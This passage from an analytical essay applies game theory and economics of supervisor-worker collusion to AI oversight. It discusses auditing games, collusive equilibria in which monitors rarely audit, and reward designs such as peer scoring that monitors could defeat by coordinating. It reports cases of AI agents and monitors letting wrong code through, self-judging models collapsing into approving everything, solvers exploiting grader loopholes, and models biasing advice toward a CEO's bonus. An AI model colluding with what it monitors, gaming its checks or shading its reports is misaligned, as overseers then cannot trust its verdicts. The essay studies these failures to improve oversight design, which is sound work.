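Now let a be the probability that the agent behaves. Not auditing earns the monitor 0, while auditing earns it (1 − a)r_catch − a·r_fp − r_audit on average. These are equal when

a = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp) = 4 / 8 = 0.5.

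So the agent behaves half the time and the monitor audits 20% of the time. On average, the agent earns 10 and the monitor earns 0. In 40% of rounds, the agent misbehaves and the monitor misses it.

In this equilibrium, each side's rewards determine what the other side does. If the principal doubles the agent's penalty, so that r_A − r_M is 20, the monitor audits half as often, but the agent still behaves only half the time. To improve the agent's behaviour, the principal has to change the monitor's rewards. For example, raising r_catch from 5 to 13 makes the agent behave 75% of the time.

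Real players may not follow these formulas. In laboratory experiments that Agarwal and colleagues cite, people inspected less when penalties rose, but offenders responded to the penalties more than the theory predicts. Language models also depart from the theory. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested six of them in matching pennies, a game with the same circular structure, where one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. Raising the first player's prize for matching on one option should change only the opponent's choices, so the first player should still pick each option half the time. When that prize was eight times the base amount, all six models picked that option in at least 95% of their replies. Some worked out the equilibrium probabilities but still argued for a single action.

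A language-model agent might therefore respond to its own penalty after all, and a monitor might audit almost always or almost never. Foster's models played one-off games from a written description, without training on the payoffs, so trained models may behave differently. The 50% and 20% are still a useful baseline for working out who would gain from collusion, though not a forecast.

### Who gains if the monitor stays silent?

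Suppose the agent always misbehaves and the monitor never audits. The agent earns 12, which is 2 more than in equilibrium, and the monitor earns 0, the same as in equilibrium. The agent therefore gets all of the joint gain of 2.

The monitor also has a good reason not to go along with this, because it would earn 4 a round by auditing an agent that always misbehaves. If the agent made a side payment of 4 for the monitor's silence, it would be left with 8, which is less than the 10 it could have earned by behaving.

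A less obvious arrangement would benefit both the monitor and the agent without any payment. Suppose the agent always misbehaves and the monitor audits 10% of the time. The agent earns 12 − 0.1 × 10 = 11, and the monitor earns 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. Both do better than in equilibrium, because the monitor no longer wastes audits on an agent that has behaved. This holds for any audit rate above zero and below 20%. At the 10% rate, the principal would see a monitor that occasionally catches misbehaviour and never raises a false alarm, while 90% of the misbehaviour goes undetected.

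This second arrangement is much more like a cartel. Both sides gain, but the monitor could earn more in any single round by auditing when it was supposed to stay silent. Something would have to deter it from doing so, possibly repeated play.

This argument depends on Ω, the agent's benefit from misbehaving. Agarwal and colleagues assume that agents get some benefit, because standard training can reward answers that are persuasive but wrong, but they do not measure how large it is. If it were zero, the agent would gain nothing from the monitor's silence and there would be no joint gain.

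### Training the two together

Agarwal and colleagues also trained a real agent and monitor, both starting from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model. The agent either wrote Python code to solve a problem or declined to answer. The monitor read the code and either wrote one test meant to expose a bug or stayed silent. Misbehaviour here means submitting wrong code, whether or not the agent knew it was wrong. The paper calls this hallucination.

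In the main version, an automatic controller switched between eight sets of rewards during training, favouring those that led to good results for the principal. It scored these results as 1 for correct code that the monitor did not flag, 0.5 for a caught bug, 0.1 for declining to answer, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a missed bug. Two of the three baselines trained both models under fixed rewards, and the third trained only the agent, for the same number of steps.

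| Training | Wrong code, as a share of all attempts and refusals |
|---|---|
| None | 61.9% |
| Agent and monitor, changing rewards | 28.6% |
| Agent and monitor, fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Agent and monitor, fixed rewards of 0 or 1 | 60.8% |
| Agent alone | 62.2% |

The rate of 28.6% is 52% below the best baseline's. Part of the improvement came from declining more often, but the agent tended to decline problems it would have got wrong. When Agarwal and colleagues forced it to answer the problems it had declined, 86% of its answers were wrong, compared with 58% when it had to answer every problem. On a separate set of programming problems, the agent submitted wrong code 57% of the time, compared with 84% for the agent trained on rewards of 0 or 1. It also solved fewer of those problems, because it declined so many. Each result comes from a single training run, so chance may account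 for some of the differences.

The experiment is good evidence that the choice of rewards affects how an agent and a monitor behave together, but it is much weaker evidence about collusion. The most relevant result is a failure in the baseline with fixed default rewards. The monitor almost stopped auditing, and partway through training it was silent 99.7% of the time. The agent kept submitting wrong code and the monitor kept letting it through, which an outsider could easily have mistaken for collusion.

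Agarwal and colleagues say the monitor had too little incentive to audit once correct code became common. But on held-out problems, wrong code still made up about 60% of the agent's output. The default rewards suggest a simpler explanation. The monitor lost no points for staying silent, even when the code was wrong. It gained 1 point for a catch, but lost 1 for a false alarm and 2 for an invalid test. A monitor that wasn't very good at writing tests would score best by staying silent, whether or not that helped the agent.

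Agarwal and colleagues did not test whether the more successful pair had come to collude, but one of their results offers indirect evidence. They took eight versions of the agent and eight of the monitor from different stages of the same training run, and tried all 64 combinations. If each pair had worked out its own way of letting bugs through, familiar partners should have served the principal worse than unfamiliar ones, just as Q-learners mostly stopped colluding when they met a new rival. Pairs from the same stage scored 0.173 on average for the principal, while all 64 pairs averaged 0.165, so there is no sign of collusion between particular partners. However, this comparison would not have revealed a way of colluding that lasted through the whole run, and Agarwal and colleagues write that their additional tests do not establish "robustness to collusion".

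*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) has been cited as evidence that solvers and auditors may collude. It studied systems where one copy of a model writes a mathematical proof, another copy grades it, and the first revises it in response. The process can settle on a wrong proof that the grader accepts. For 28 of 30 problems, one such system produced a proof that got full marks from its own grader five times out of five, but most of these proofs were completely wrong. Nothing rewarded the grader for agreeing, though. Dang and colleagues found that the solver had exploited a loophole in the grader's instructions to get the high marks. A failed check is therefore not by itself evidence that both sides gained.

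### Rewards that cancel out

A principal can rule out a joint gain by making one side lose exactly what the other side wins. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google DeepMind model to solve mathematics problems in the role of generator and to argue that the solutions were wrong in the role of critic. A weaker model judged each exchange several times. The generator earned the share of the judge's votes that favoured it, and the critic earned the rest. Apart from penalties for bad formatting or excessive length, their rewards always added up to 1, so the two roles had nothing to gain from cooperating.

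When the generator was trained on the judge's verdicts without a critic, the judge became less and less reliable as the generator learned to exploit its mistakes. Adding the critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the generator's peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. In early runs, though, the critic won almost every exchange by writing at great length, because the judge was biased towards longer arguments, so Kenton and colleagues had to limit how much it could write. Because their rewards cancelled out, the generator and critic had no incentive to collude, but the critic was still rewarded as much for a false criticism that convinced the judge as for a true one.

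Two models' rewards can also conflict without adding up to a fixed total. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, trained one model to write code and another to write tests that the code would fail. The coder earns more when its code passes and the tester earns more when it doesn't, but half of the tester's reward is for writing valid tests. Suppose all the tests are valid, there are no earlier failures on record, and the code passes a share P of the tests. The coder then earns P and the tester earns 0.5 + 0.5(1 − P), for a total of 1 + 0.5P. The total is highest when the tests are so easy that the code passes them all. As in the auditing game, cooperating would raise the total, but the agent (here, the coder) would get all of the gain and the tester would earn less.

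### Rewards that both sides share

Suppose the monitor in the auditing game instead earns 5 whenever the agent's work goes through and nothing when it rejects the work, and still loses 1 for each audit. Without an audit, it earns 5 whatever the agent does. With an audit, it earns 4 if the agent behaves and −1 if the agent misbehaves. So the monitor should never audit, and the agent should always misbehave, which earns the agent 12.

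When the monitor and the agent both earn more from approved work, neither could do better by changing its own behaviour. This is the crucial difference from the sellers, who would each earn more in a single round by breaking their arrangement. The monitor and the agent don't need a bargain, trust or any threat of punishment to collude, because each is already rewarded for it.

A monitor can be rewarded this way by accident when one model does both jobs, though doing it on purpose would be an obvious mistake. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a model to follow instructions, using its own judgement of its answers as the reward. The model could increase its reward by writing better answers or by becoming a more lenient judge. Over 400 training steps, the reward it gave itself rose, while its score on an independent test of instruction-following fell from 73.9% to 55.1%.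 Dash and colleagues call this "always-yes collapse".

In another run, a frozen copy of the starting model did the judging, and after 200 steps the score was 73.8%, almost exactly where it began. The frozen judge was just as similar to the agent at the start, but training could not make it more lenient. The comparison is rough because the runs differed in length and some other details, but it suggests that the collapse came from training the judge on its own approvals, and that similarity alone was not enough to cause it.

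The same problem can arise when one model writes both code and tests. Wang and colleagues give "self-collusion" as one reason to train a separate tester, warning that a model that can see its own code could write trivial tests to collect an easy reward. Their single-model baseline hid the code from the part that wrote the tests, so it does not show how common self-collusion would be if the code were visible. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a similar point that rewarding a test whenever correct code passes it would favor the easiest tests. Its own reward also depends on how much incorrect code fails the test.

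### Does it help to reward accuracy?

The natural alternative is to reward the monitor for being right. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) proposed this for two AI systems, a prover and a verifier. The prover earns a reward when the verifier answers "yes", even if that answer is wrong, and the verifier earns a reward when it answers correctly. Their interests therefore conflict only when "yes" is the wrong answer.

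But a monitor rewarded for correct verdicts may still approve work without checking it if the agent is usually right. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a game that Shi and two co-authors designed. Two agents each complete a task and then judge the other's work, ten times in a row. Both receive the same reward, 10 points for each correct verdict. Under the rules, they may accept work only after receiving the complete log of how the other agent did it. But the logs are too long to send, so an agent that follows the rules must reject all work.

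The other agent's work is correct 87% of the time, so accepting it without the log earns 8.7 points on average and rejecting it earns 1.3, whatever verdict the other agent gives. With Qwen3.6-27B, a mid-sized open model, both agents accepted without the log in 65% of rounds, but never in the first round. They learned to do it because they kept getting feedback that their rejections were wrong.

Luo and colleagues count a round as collusive if both agents accept without the log. That could mean that the agents are trading favours, each approving the other's work so that the other will do the same. One of their experiments tested this by pairing an ordinary agent with one trained to follow the rule, which hardly ever accepted without the log. If the ordinary agent had been trading favours, it should have stopped when it got none in return. It accepted without the log in 69.0% of its verdicts,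 compared with 72.5% when its partner was another ordinary agent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The ordinary agents were colluding by this definition, but apparently without any bargain between them.

The harm to the principal is also less obvious than in the other cases. Most of the accepted work was correct, though about one verdict in ten was an approval of faulty work. The approvals were based on the other agent's good track record, although the principal had asked for them to be based on evidence.

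A larger penalty for approving faulty work is not a reliable solution. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1, a wrong one costs 1, and accepting faulty work costs an extra λ. Luo and colleagues show that if the agent's work is correct with probability p, a monitor without evidence will do better by accepting unless

λ ≥ (4p − 2) / (1 − p).

The penalty has to be about 11 at 87%, 36 at 95%, and 196 at 99%. In the auditing game too, an audit is worth less to the monitor the more often the agent behaves. So in both cases the monitor has less reason to check a more reliable agent, even though it isn't rewarded for approval itself.

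Luo and colleagues had more success with a reward that depended on whether the agent had the log. During training, an agent without the log got 0 for rejecting the work and −1 for accepting it, however good it was. An agent with the log got 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. After training, the agents colluded in 1% of rounds on tasks they had not trained on, down from 65%, and did their own tasks about as well as before.

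The objection that a monitor and an agent have no joint gain is therefore right when their rewards always add up to the same total, but wrong in the auditing game if the agent benefits from misbehaving, and wrong when both sides earn more from approval. The pricing experiments are most relevant to the auditing game, where both sides could gain from colluding but the monitor would have a reason to break the arrangement. When both sides earn more from approval, collusion is easier than it is for sellers, and it can happen even if algorithms never learn to sustain a cartel.

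## Is collusion between supervisor and worker a closer model than a cartel?

In the auditing game, the agent kept the whole gain if the monitor never audited, so the monitor would have needed something in return. In contrast, each seller in a cartel profits directly from the high price. A monitor and an agent are more like a factory foreman and a worker whose mistakes the foreman could report. Economists have studied this kind of collusion since the 1980s and have tested remedies on real auditors.

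### What it takes to keep a supervisor honest

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), an early version of the 1986 article that started this line of research, describes organisations with three levels. An agent does the work, a principal pays for it, and a supervisor sees things about the work that the principal can't. Tirole's examples include a foreman who supervises a worker for a manager, and an adviser who supervises a PhD student for the economics profession.

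In one example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and the principal can see only that the parts have arrived. A production engineer inspects a sample and reports how many are faulty. If the principal could observe every payment between the worker and the engineer, it would work well to pay the engineer a fixed wage, so that the engineer gained nothing by lying, and to pay the worker less when the report was bad. But if the worker can secretly give the engineer something, even a small gift is enough to get a bad report suppressed, because the report would cost the worker money and the engineer loses nothing by suppressing it. The principal then learns nothing and might as well not employ the engineer.

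The 1986 model gave the supervisor less freedom. Baliga's *Monitoring and Collusion with “Soft” Information* describes the supervisor's information in that model as "verifiable but hideable". The supervisor can show proof of bad work or hide it by claiming to have found nothing, but can't forge it. The principal can therefore offer a reward for proof without encouraging false accusations.

Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, worked out how large this reward has to be when a government agency supervises a firm on behalf of Congress. Let B be the agent's stake, meaning what the agent would lose if the proof came out. Let R be what the supervisor earns for showing the proof, beyond what it earns for reporting nothing. The agent can make a *side payment*, which is anything of value that one colluding party gives the other. Side payments are often wasteful,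 so suppose that giving the supervisor something worth 1 costs the agent 1 + c. The agent will spend at most B, which is worth B / (1 + c) to the supervisor. No deal can therefore make both of them better off if

R ≥ B / (1 + c).

Suppose a company pays a contractor 100 for a batch of parts, but only 40 if the supervisor proves that the batch is faulty. The contractor stands to lose 60. If side payments waste nothing (c = 0) and the supervisor would earn 50 for the proof, the contractor can offer 55 for silence, and both come out 5 ahead. If the reward is 60, no offer leaves both better off. If c is 0.5, the contractor's 60 is worth only 40 to the supervisor, so a reward of 40 is enough to prevent the deal. If c is 2, the required reward falls to 20.

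When c is 0, the company saves no money by catching a faulty batch, because the 60 it withholds from the contractor goes to the supervisor. The company still benefits because the contractor has a reason to make good parts. Che, Huang and Zhang (2021), in *Supervisory Efficiency and Collusion in a Multiple-Agent Hierarchy*, describe a case where the agent gets nothing after a bad report, so the agent's entire wage is at stake and the supervisor's reward has to match it.

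The company could also reduce the stake. If it paid 70 for a batch with proven faults, the stake would be 30 and the required reward would halve, but the contractor would have less reason to avoid faults. Laffont and Tirole's main result is that some reduction is worthwhile. In their model, Congress should weaken the firm's incentives to cut costs, because the firm then has less to gain from the agency's silence. Nobody pays a bribe in their solution, but the possibility of bribery still costs the public money, so the number of corrupt deals that come to light is a poor measure of how much collusion matters.

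Side payments between people are rarely cash. Tirole mentions workers who refrain from complaints and strikes, students who do research for their adviser, and defence contractors who later hire the officials they dealt with. These favours are harder to use as evidence, since a contractor can say it hired the official for their talent. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, argue that a firm may prefer promising a job to paying a hidden bribe, because a visible habit of hiring lenient regulators makes the promise believable.

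This is harder when a supervisor can offer only an opinion, because a supervisor who earns 60 for a bad report, and needs no proof, has a reason to invent one. According to Che and colleagues, Tirole concluded that a supervisor whose information is entirely unverifiable would be useless. Later work was less pessimistic. *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003) models a supervisor who doesn't know everything the agent knows, which makes their side deals less efficient and benefits the principal. If the supervisor knew the agent's costs exactly, the two could act as one and the supervisor's reports would be worthless to the principal, so more information doesn't always make a supervisor more useful.

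Suppressing a report also doesn't always harm the principal. Che and colleagues consider a supervisor who watches two agents and sometimes makes mistakes. If the contract gives both agents good reason to work, a report that both were idle is almost certainly wrong, and the principal does better by paying them as if they had worked. When the supervisor is moderately accurate, a contract that leaves room for some collusion is better for the principal than one that rules it out.

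### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on human supervisors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants with high pollution potential must submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial that randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants in two regions to a new system.

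Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them from a central fund. Technical staff from other institutions repeated the auditors' measurements after a random 20% of visits, usually within days. Auditors earned a flat 45,000 rupees per plant in the first year and between 35,000 and 52,500 in the second, depending on their accuracy.

The table shows how many readings for airborne particles fell just below the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it.

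| | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Repeat measurements just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that chose and paid their auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new system | 39% | 14% |

Auditors under the old system had evidently been writing down whatever number would pass. The new system reduced this misreporting by about half. Plants also responded to the new system, and were emitting less pollution about six months after the last audits. In a separate part of the trial, doubling government inspections from two to four a year had no significant effect on pollution.

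In the supervisor model's terms, a plant's side payment to its auditor was its business, which it could take elsewhere if the auditor reported too much. The new system removed that payment and also rewarded accuracy. Duflo and colleagues changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so the trial can't show how much each change contributed.

Some auditors may have had no findings to hide because they never inspected the plants. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the trial, cost around 40,000. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish paying a supervisor to misreport from paying one to stop monitoring. The arrangement in the auditing game where the monitor rarely audits is the second type.

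Tirole predicted that long relationships would make collusion easier, because each side has more time to return a favour. As support, he noted that organisations move their managers around and hire outside consultants. Gujarat already barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, but auditors still misreported. An auditor known for leniency can presumably find another plant.

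Findings on financial auditors are less uniform. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (Wang, 2026) reviews studies in which auditors were more lenient when they wanted to keep a client, and in which partners whose pay depended on keeping clients demanded smaller corrections. Employment ties between the audit firm and the client also made auditors less sceptical. But strong competition for promotion made auditors stricter with an important client, and auditors who felt that a client was pressing them hard proposed larger corrections. A recent synthesis of research on auditor independence found mixed effects that depend on the context.

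### Language models under pressure from a client

For the supervisor model to apply to AI, the agent must be able to give the monitor something it wants. Wang's own experiment comes close to testing this. In it, a language model assisted a fictional human auditor, senior associate Jordan Lee, by estimating what a manufacturer should record in its accounts. In one case, the manufacturer had set aside $850,000 for customers who might not pay, while the audit team expected $1.95 million. Management attributed half the gap to each of two customers but supplied documents for only one, so the evidence supported $1.4 million.

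After the model gave its estimate, the partner in charge of the audit, a colleague at Lee's level, or the client's chief financial officer (CFO) disputed it without offering new evidence. Each asked for a lower figure in some trials and a higher one in others. A lower figure would make the client's profits look better. In some messages, the CFO added that the client would be recruiting next year and that Lee would have a good chance if the audit went well. The partner sometimes hinted at a promotion. For comparison, other messages contained a neutral remark of similar length about an office move or a meeting.

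Wang tested nine current models and collected 6,480 replies to these follow-up messages, but analysed only the 5,565 that followed a correct first estimate. When the CFO asked for a lower figure and offered nothing, the models lowered their estimates in 2 of 371 trials. The hints about jobs and promotion made the models less compliant. The models moved their estimates as requested in 52 of 1,484 trials with a hint, compared with 194 of 1,484 with a neutral remark. Many instead referred the matter to someone more senior, and the table shows how often.

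| Models | Partner, neutral remark | Partner, promotion hint | CFO, neutral remark | CFO, job hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-6 models | 1% | 72% | 0% | 97% |
| Three Claude 5.5 models | 8% | 3% | 3% | 67% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 3% | 29% | 100% |
| Granite 4.2 30B | 3% | 9% | 0% | 3% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 20% | 45% | 9% | 98% |

The client hinted at the sort of side payment that works on human regulators, and eight of the nine models treated the hint as a warning sign. The exception, Granite, had reached the correct first estimate in only a third of its attempts.

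Instructions from the partner, their superior, affected the models more than offers from the client. Gemma lowered its estimate in all 38 trials where the partner asked it to, without any inducement, and Qwen did so in 43 of 48. The GPT-6 and Claude models hardly ever lowered their estimates, but they raised them in 25% of trials when the partner asked for a higher figure, compared with 4% when asked only to confirm the estimate.

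Wang tested whether a model would help a human auditor act on a mild inducement, and found that it mostly wouldn't. That is reassuring, but it is a narrower question than whether an AI monitor would collude with an AI agent. All the pressure came from humans, and the CFO offered the job to Lee. The experiment offered the models nothing, and it isn't obvious what it could have offered them.

### Favouring the boss without any payment

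A model may also favour someone's interests without being asked to. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight mostly older models, including o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, how much a fictional company should spend on a research programme or a marketing campaign. The chief executive (CEO) would receive a $250,000 bonus if the company's operating income reached $9.8 million. In half the trials the company was on course to pass that target, and in the other half it was $30,000 short, so cutting the spending would secure the bonus. So and Imas told the model to be objective and said that it reported to either the CEO, the board of directors or an external audit firm.

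Across 5,757 trials, models that reported to the CEO cut 8.1 percentage points more of the budget when the bonus was at stake. The increase was 3.5 points for models reporting to the board and 4.3 for those reporting to the auditor. The bonus had no such effect on an equipment purchase that didn't count towards operating income, which suggests that the models were responding to the target and not just being cautious. Five of the eight models showed a clear effect when reporting to the CEO.

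The 3.8-point difference between the CEO and the auditor could still be due to chance (p = 0.065 on a one-sided test). A follow-up gives better evidence of favouritism. In it, So and Imas kept the model reporting to the CEO but changed who would get the bonus. The models cut 12.2 points more when the CEO stood to gain, and 4.2 points more when another executive did.

Another follow-up is harder to explain as loyalty to the CEO. When the documents stated how much future value the company would lose by cutting, models reporting to the CEO cut only 0.9 points more with the bonus at stake, while models reporting to the auditor cut 6.9 points less. The 7.8-point gap therefore came almost entirely from greater strictness under the auditor. That figure excludes DeepSeek-R1, which So and Imas dropped after seeing that it showed a strong effect in the opposite direction. Including it reduces the gap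 to 4.2 points. Who a model reports to seems to matter, but not always because of loyalty to the CEO.

The models in this study advised the CEO rather than monitoring the CEO's conduct, so their bias favored someone above them in the hierarchy. A foreman who covers for his workers favors those below him, though Tirole's theory also allows for collusion between the upper levels. The biased advice still harmed the shareholders, and the CEO paid the models nothing for it.

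This seems to conflict with Wang's results, but the studies tested different situations. Wang's client openly disputed a figure and mentioned a job in the same message, which professional ethics codes treat as a threat to an auditor's independence. In So and Imas's main experiment, nobody asked for a favour, and the bonus terms appeared in a document. Spelling out the conflict helped there as well. When the instructions said that the bonus was a conflict of interest and must not influence the recommendation, the effect fell from 9.7 points to 1.9 in the four models tested. Wang's models were also newer, so we can't tell from these studies how much of the difference is due to the open request and how much to the models.

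### Which parts depend on human wants?

The supervisor model describes the flow of information in AI oversight better than the cartel model does. A monitor may read thousands of lines of code, and it can leave things out of its report, which is all the principal reads. The distinction between proof and opinion also applies. A test that the code fails is proof that anyone can rerun, while a suspicion score of 8 out of 10 is an opinion. A principal can safely offer the monitor a large reward for finding such tests, provided they are valid, but a large reward for high suspicion scores would train it to raise false alarms.

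Rewarding the supervisor is easier with AI. Congress has to raise taxes to pay a regulator, but a developer can make a training reward as large as it likes, because the reward is only a number. As in the regulatory case, the agent has a stake in the monitor's report, at least during training, whenever the report lowers the agent's reward.

The analogy is weakest on side payments. A foreman wants a quiet workshop, and a regulator wants a good job later. Tirole (1993) argues in *The Internal Organization of Government* that officials, who seldom receive performance pay, work largely to impress whoever might promote, hire or re-elect them. A language model has no wage or career, and an agent normally has nothing to pay it with. If side payments are impossible, c is infinite and the required reward is zero, so a monitor with a fixed reward should report honestly.

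An agent might reward a monitor without money in two ways. In the auditing game, an agent that always misbehaved gave the monitor more successful audits, so its misbehavior was a kind of reward. Two systems that judge each other's work could also trade lenient verdicts, although Luo and colleagues found approvals that continued when the other agent gave none in return.

But the prediction that an unpaid monitor will be honest also assumes that a supervisor tells the truth when it has nothing to gain by lying. Many of the models that So and Imas tested shaded their advice even though they had nothing to gain. Tirole counted mutual affection among the hidden transfers between a foreman and his workers. Treating a language model's deference the same way might save the supervisor-worker model, but it would make the condition useless, because nobody could say what B or c was, or how large a reward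 would outweigh them.

The Gujarat evidence is most relevant where the people who choose an AI monitor have a reason to prefer a lenient one. Suppose a software team chooses the monitor for its own coding agent and can replace a strict monitor with a more lenient one whenever the warnings slow the team down. The team is then in much the same position as a plant choosing its auditor. Over time, the monitors that remain in use will tend to be lenient, even if none of them has a goal of staying in use.

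## Does it matter that the objectives are trained and not chosen?

Researchers gave the sellers in the pricing experiments the objective of making a profit, much as a developer gives a monitor its job. The sellers did not choose that objective, as a firm does. So the fact that monitors and agents get their aims from training does not seem to be a reason against applying evidence about these sellers to AI oversight.

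### Rewards, instructions and dispositions

An AI system's "objective" can mean the reward that shaped it in training, the instruction in its prompt, or the dispositions it ended up with (how it tends to behave across situations).

Calvano's Q-learners had no instructions. Each learned from a reward, which was the profit it made in that market against that rival. The GPT-4 sellers that Fish and colleagues tested had no training in the market and got the aim of maximising profit from their prompt. A monitor can get its objective either way. Agarwal and colleagues trained theirs on rewards for catching bugs, but a company can also tell a general-purpose model to report problems.

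In both kinds of pricing experiment, the sellers' dispositions differed slightly from the objective their designers had set. The Q-learners learned from profit alone but missed more profitable plans, and the patient GPT-5-mini sellers charged so much that they earned little more than they would have under competition. The pricing evidence therefore already includes this mismatch, which developers of monitors also face.

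A more important difference is who would want to correct the result. The owner of a pricing algorithm that colludes has little reason to retrain it, while a company whose monitor covers for its agent would want the developer to change the training. That would help only if training can change how much AI systems collude.

### Training sellers to be selfish or moral

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They started with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate but each earns more by defecting. In their version, one player moves first and the other sees that move before replying. GPT-4o cooperated 97% of the time as first mover, compared with 30% for people in an earlier experiment, and the size of the payoffs made little difference. It still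 cooperated at high rates when its prompt told it to be purely self-interested.

Lu and colleagues then *fine-tuned* the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. They made two versions. The selfish version learned to maximise its own expected payoff. The moral version learned to maximise

(1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x),

where x is the player's own strategy, y is what it expects the other player to do, and π is its own payoff. The second term is what the player would earn if the other player behaved exactly as it does. It represents Kant's idea that one should act only in ways that everyone could adopt. The weight κ was 0.5.

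Each version trained on 400 examples that worked out the best choice in a prisoner's dilemma step by step. In one example, two cooperators earn 81 each and two defectors earn 38 each, while a player who defects against a cooperator earns 90 and leaves the other with 34. The examples assume that 28% of people cooperate after the first mover cooperates, and 11% after the first mover defects. A selfish first mover should therefore cooperate, since this earns 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2 on average, compared with 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7 for defecting. A selfish second mover should always defect.

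None of the examples mentioned prices. Lu and colleagues then put the models into Calvano's market for 300 rounds with the two prompts from Fish's experiment. P1 stresses long-run profit, and P2 points out that undercutting raises sales. The table shows average prices over the last 20 rounds and how far they were from the competitive price of 1.47.

| Sellers | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two GPT-4o models without fine-tuning | 1.84 (+25%) | 1.53 (+4%) |
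| Two selfish models | 1.73 (+17%) | 1.48 (0%) |
| Two moral models | 1.64 (+11%) | 1.44 (−3%) |
| One selfish, one moral | 1.67 (+13%) | 1.49 (+1%) |

Both kinds of fine-tuning lowered prices. Under P1, they cut the excess over the competitive price by about a third for the selfish pair and by more than half for the moral pair, but every pair still charged more than the competitive price. Changing the prompt from P1 to P2 had a larger effect, lowering the matched pairs' prices by 0.20 to 0.31, compared with 0.05 to 0.20 for fine-tuning. Pairing a selfish seller with a moral one gave prices close to those of the matched pairs, so a difference in aims was not enough to restore competition.

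These results rest on at most three runs for each entry in the table. The moral sellers rarely changed their price once they had settled on one, so 20 rounds from the same run provide little more information than a single round. Lu and colleagues also did not fine-tune a model on neutral examples for comparison. Practice at calculating payoffs might have lowered prices regardless of the preference the examples expressed.

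Lu and colleagues describe the moral sellers' low prices as consistent with a preference for behaviour that everyone could adopt. A bigger problem with this interpretation is that, under their formula, such a preference makes a seller *more* willing to collude, because it takes into account what the seller would earn if the other seller did the same, but not the effect on customers. Take the two sellers who earn 15 each at the high price and 10 each at the low price, and suppose one of them expects the other to charge the high price. A selfish seller would undercut, because it would earn 20 instead of 15. A moral seller would give equal weight to the 20 it would earn by undercutting alone and the 10 it would earn if both cut their prices. It would therefore value undercutting at 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 15, the same as charging the high price.

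In Calvano's market, the formula implies that two moral sellers would charge about 1.71 in a single round, compared with 1.47 for two selfish ones. Under both prompts, however, the models fine-tuned to be selfish charged more than those fine-tuned to be moral. Repeated play might explain why selfish sellers charged more than 1.47 under P1, but it gives moral sellers no obvious reason to charge less. The experiment therefore suggests that training can change how much models collude, but not that these models acquired the preferences they were trained on.

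### What designers can do that an antitrust authority can't

An antitrust authority has to accept that firms want profit. It can fine them for colluding, but only after proving its case, and no fine can take more than a firm has. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) analyses a designer with far more power. The designer doesn't know its AI agents' preferences or capabilities, but it can attach a reward or penalty of any size to any combination of reports and actions, without giving up anything itself. If an agent gets a private benefit from an action, the designer can subtract the same amount from the agent's reward.

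One of their methods is *peer scoring*, which rewards each agent according to how its report compares with another agent's. It is useful when nobody can check the reports against the truth. Their numerical example is abstract, but it can also describe two monitors that review the same programs. Half the programs are flawed, and each flaw is visible to exactly one monitor. The company wants to ship only sound programs, while both monitors would prefer to ship everything. After cancelling out that preference, the company gives each monitor the following reward.

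| This monitor's report | Other monitor reports "clean" | Other monitor reports "flaw" |
|---|---|---|
| "Clean" | 7 | 1 |
| "Flaw" | 9 | −9 |

Suppose the other monitor is honest. If a monitor sees nothing wrong, there is a one-in-three chance that the other has found a flaw. Reporting "clean" then earns it 2/3 × 7 + 1/3 × 1 = 5 on average, and reporting "flaw" earns it only 3. If a monitor does see a flaw, the other has seen nothing, so it earns 9 by reporting the flaw and 7 by hiding it. Honesty is best in both cases, and the company always makes the right decision. Bergemann and colleagues prove that peer scoring can work much more generally, as long as agents with different private information or aims also have different beliefs about the other agents, and the designer knows those beliefs.

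However, their proof only addresses whether one agent would gain by lying or disobeying while the others remain honest. It doesn't cover agents that coordinate their reports. In this example, an honest monitor earns 6 on average, but if both monitors always report "clean", each earns 7 and every flawed program ships. Making all the rewards larger would not help, because the gain from colluding would grow too.

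This arrangement has the same structure as the sellers' cartel. Either monitor could earn 9 in a single round by reporting a flaw, so collusion would last only if something deterred them from reporting. If the monitors could see each other's reports and threatened to report honestly forever after a betrayal, they would need a discount factor of at least (9 − 7) / (9 − 6), or about 0.67, compared with 0.5 for the two sellers. A designer who relies on peer scoring could therefore create the conditions that make evidence about cartels relevant.

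The reports can also become useless without any threat. Suppose one monitor always reports a flaw and the other always reports "clean", whatever they see. They earn 9 and 1 respectively, and neither would do better by changing its reports. The company then never ships anything and learns nothing. Bergemann and colleagues leave to future work the harder problem of designing rewards that robustly rule out such equilibria.

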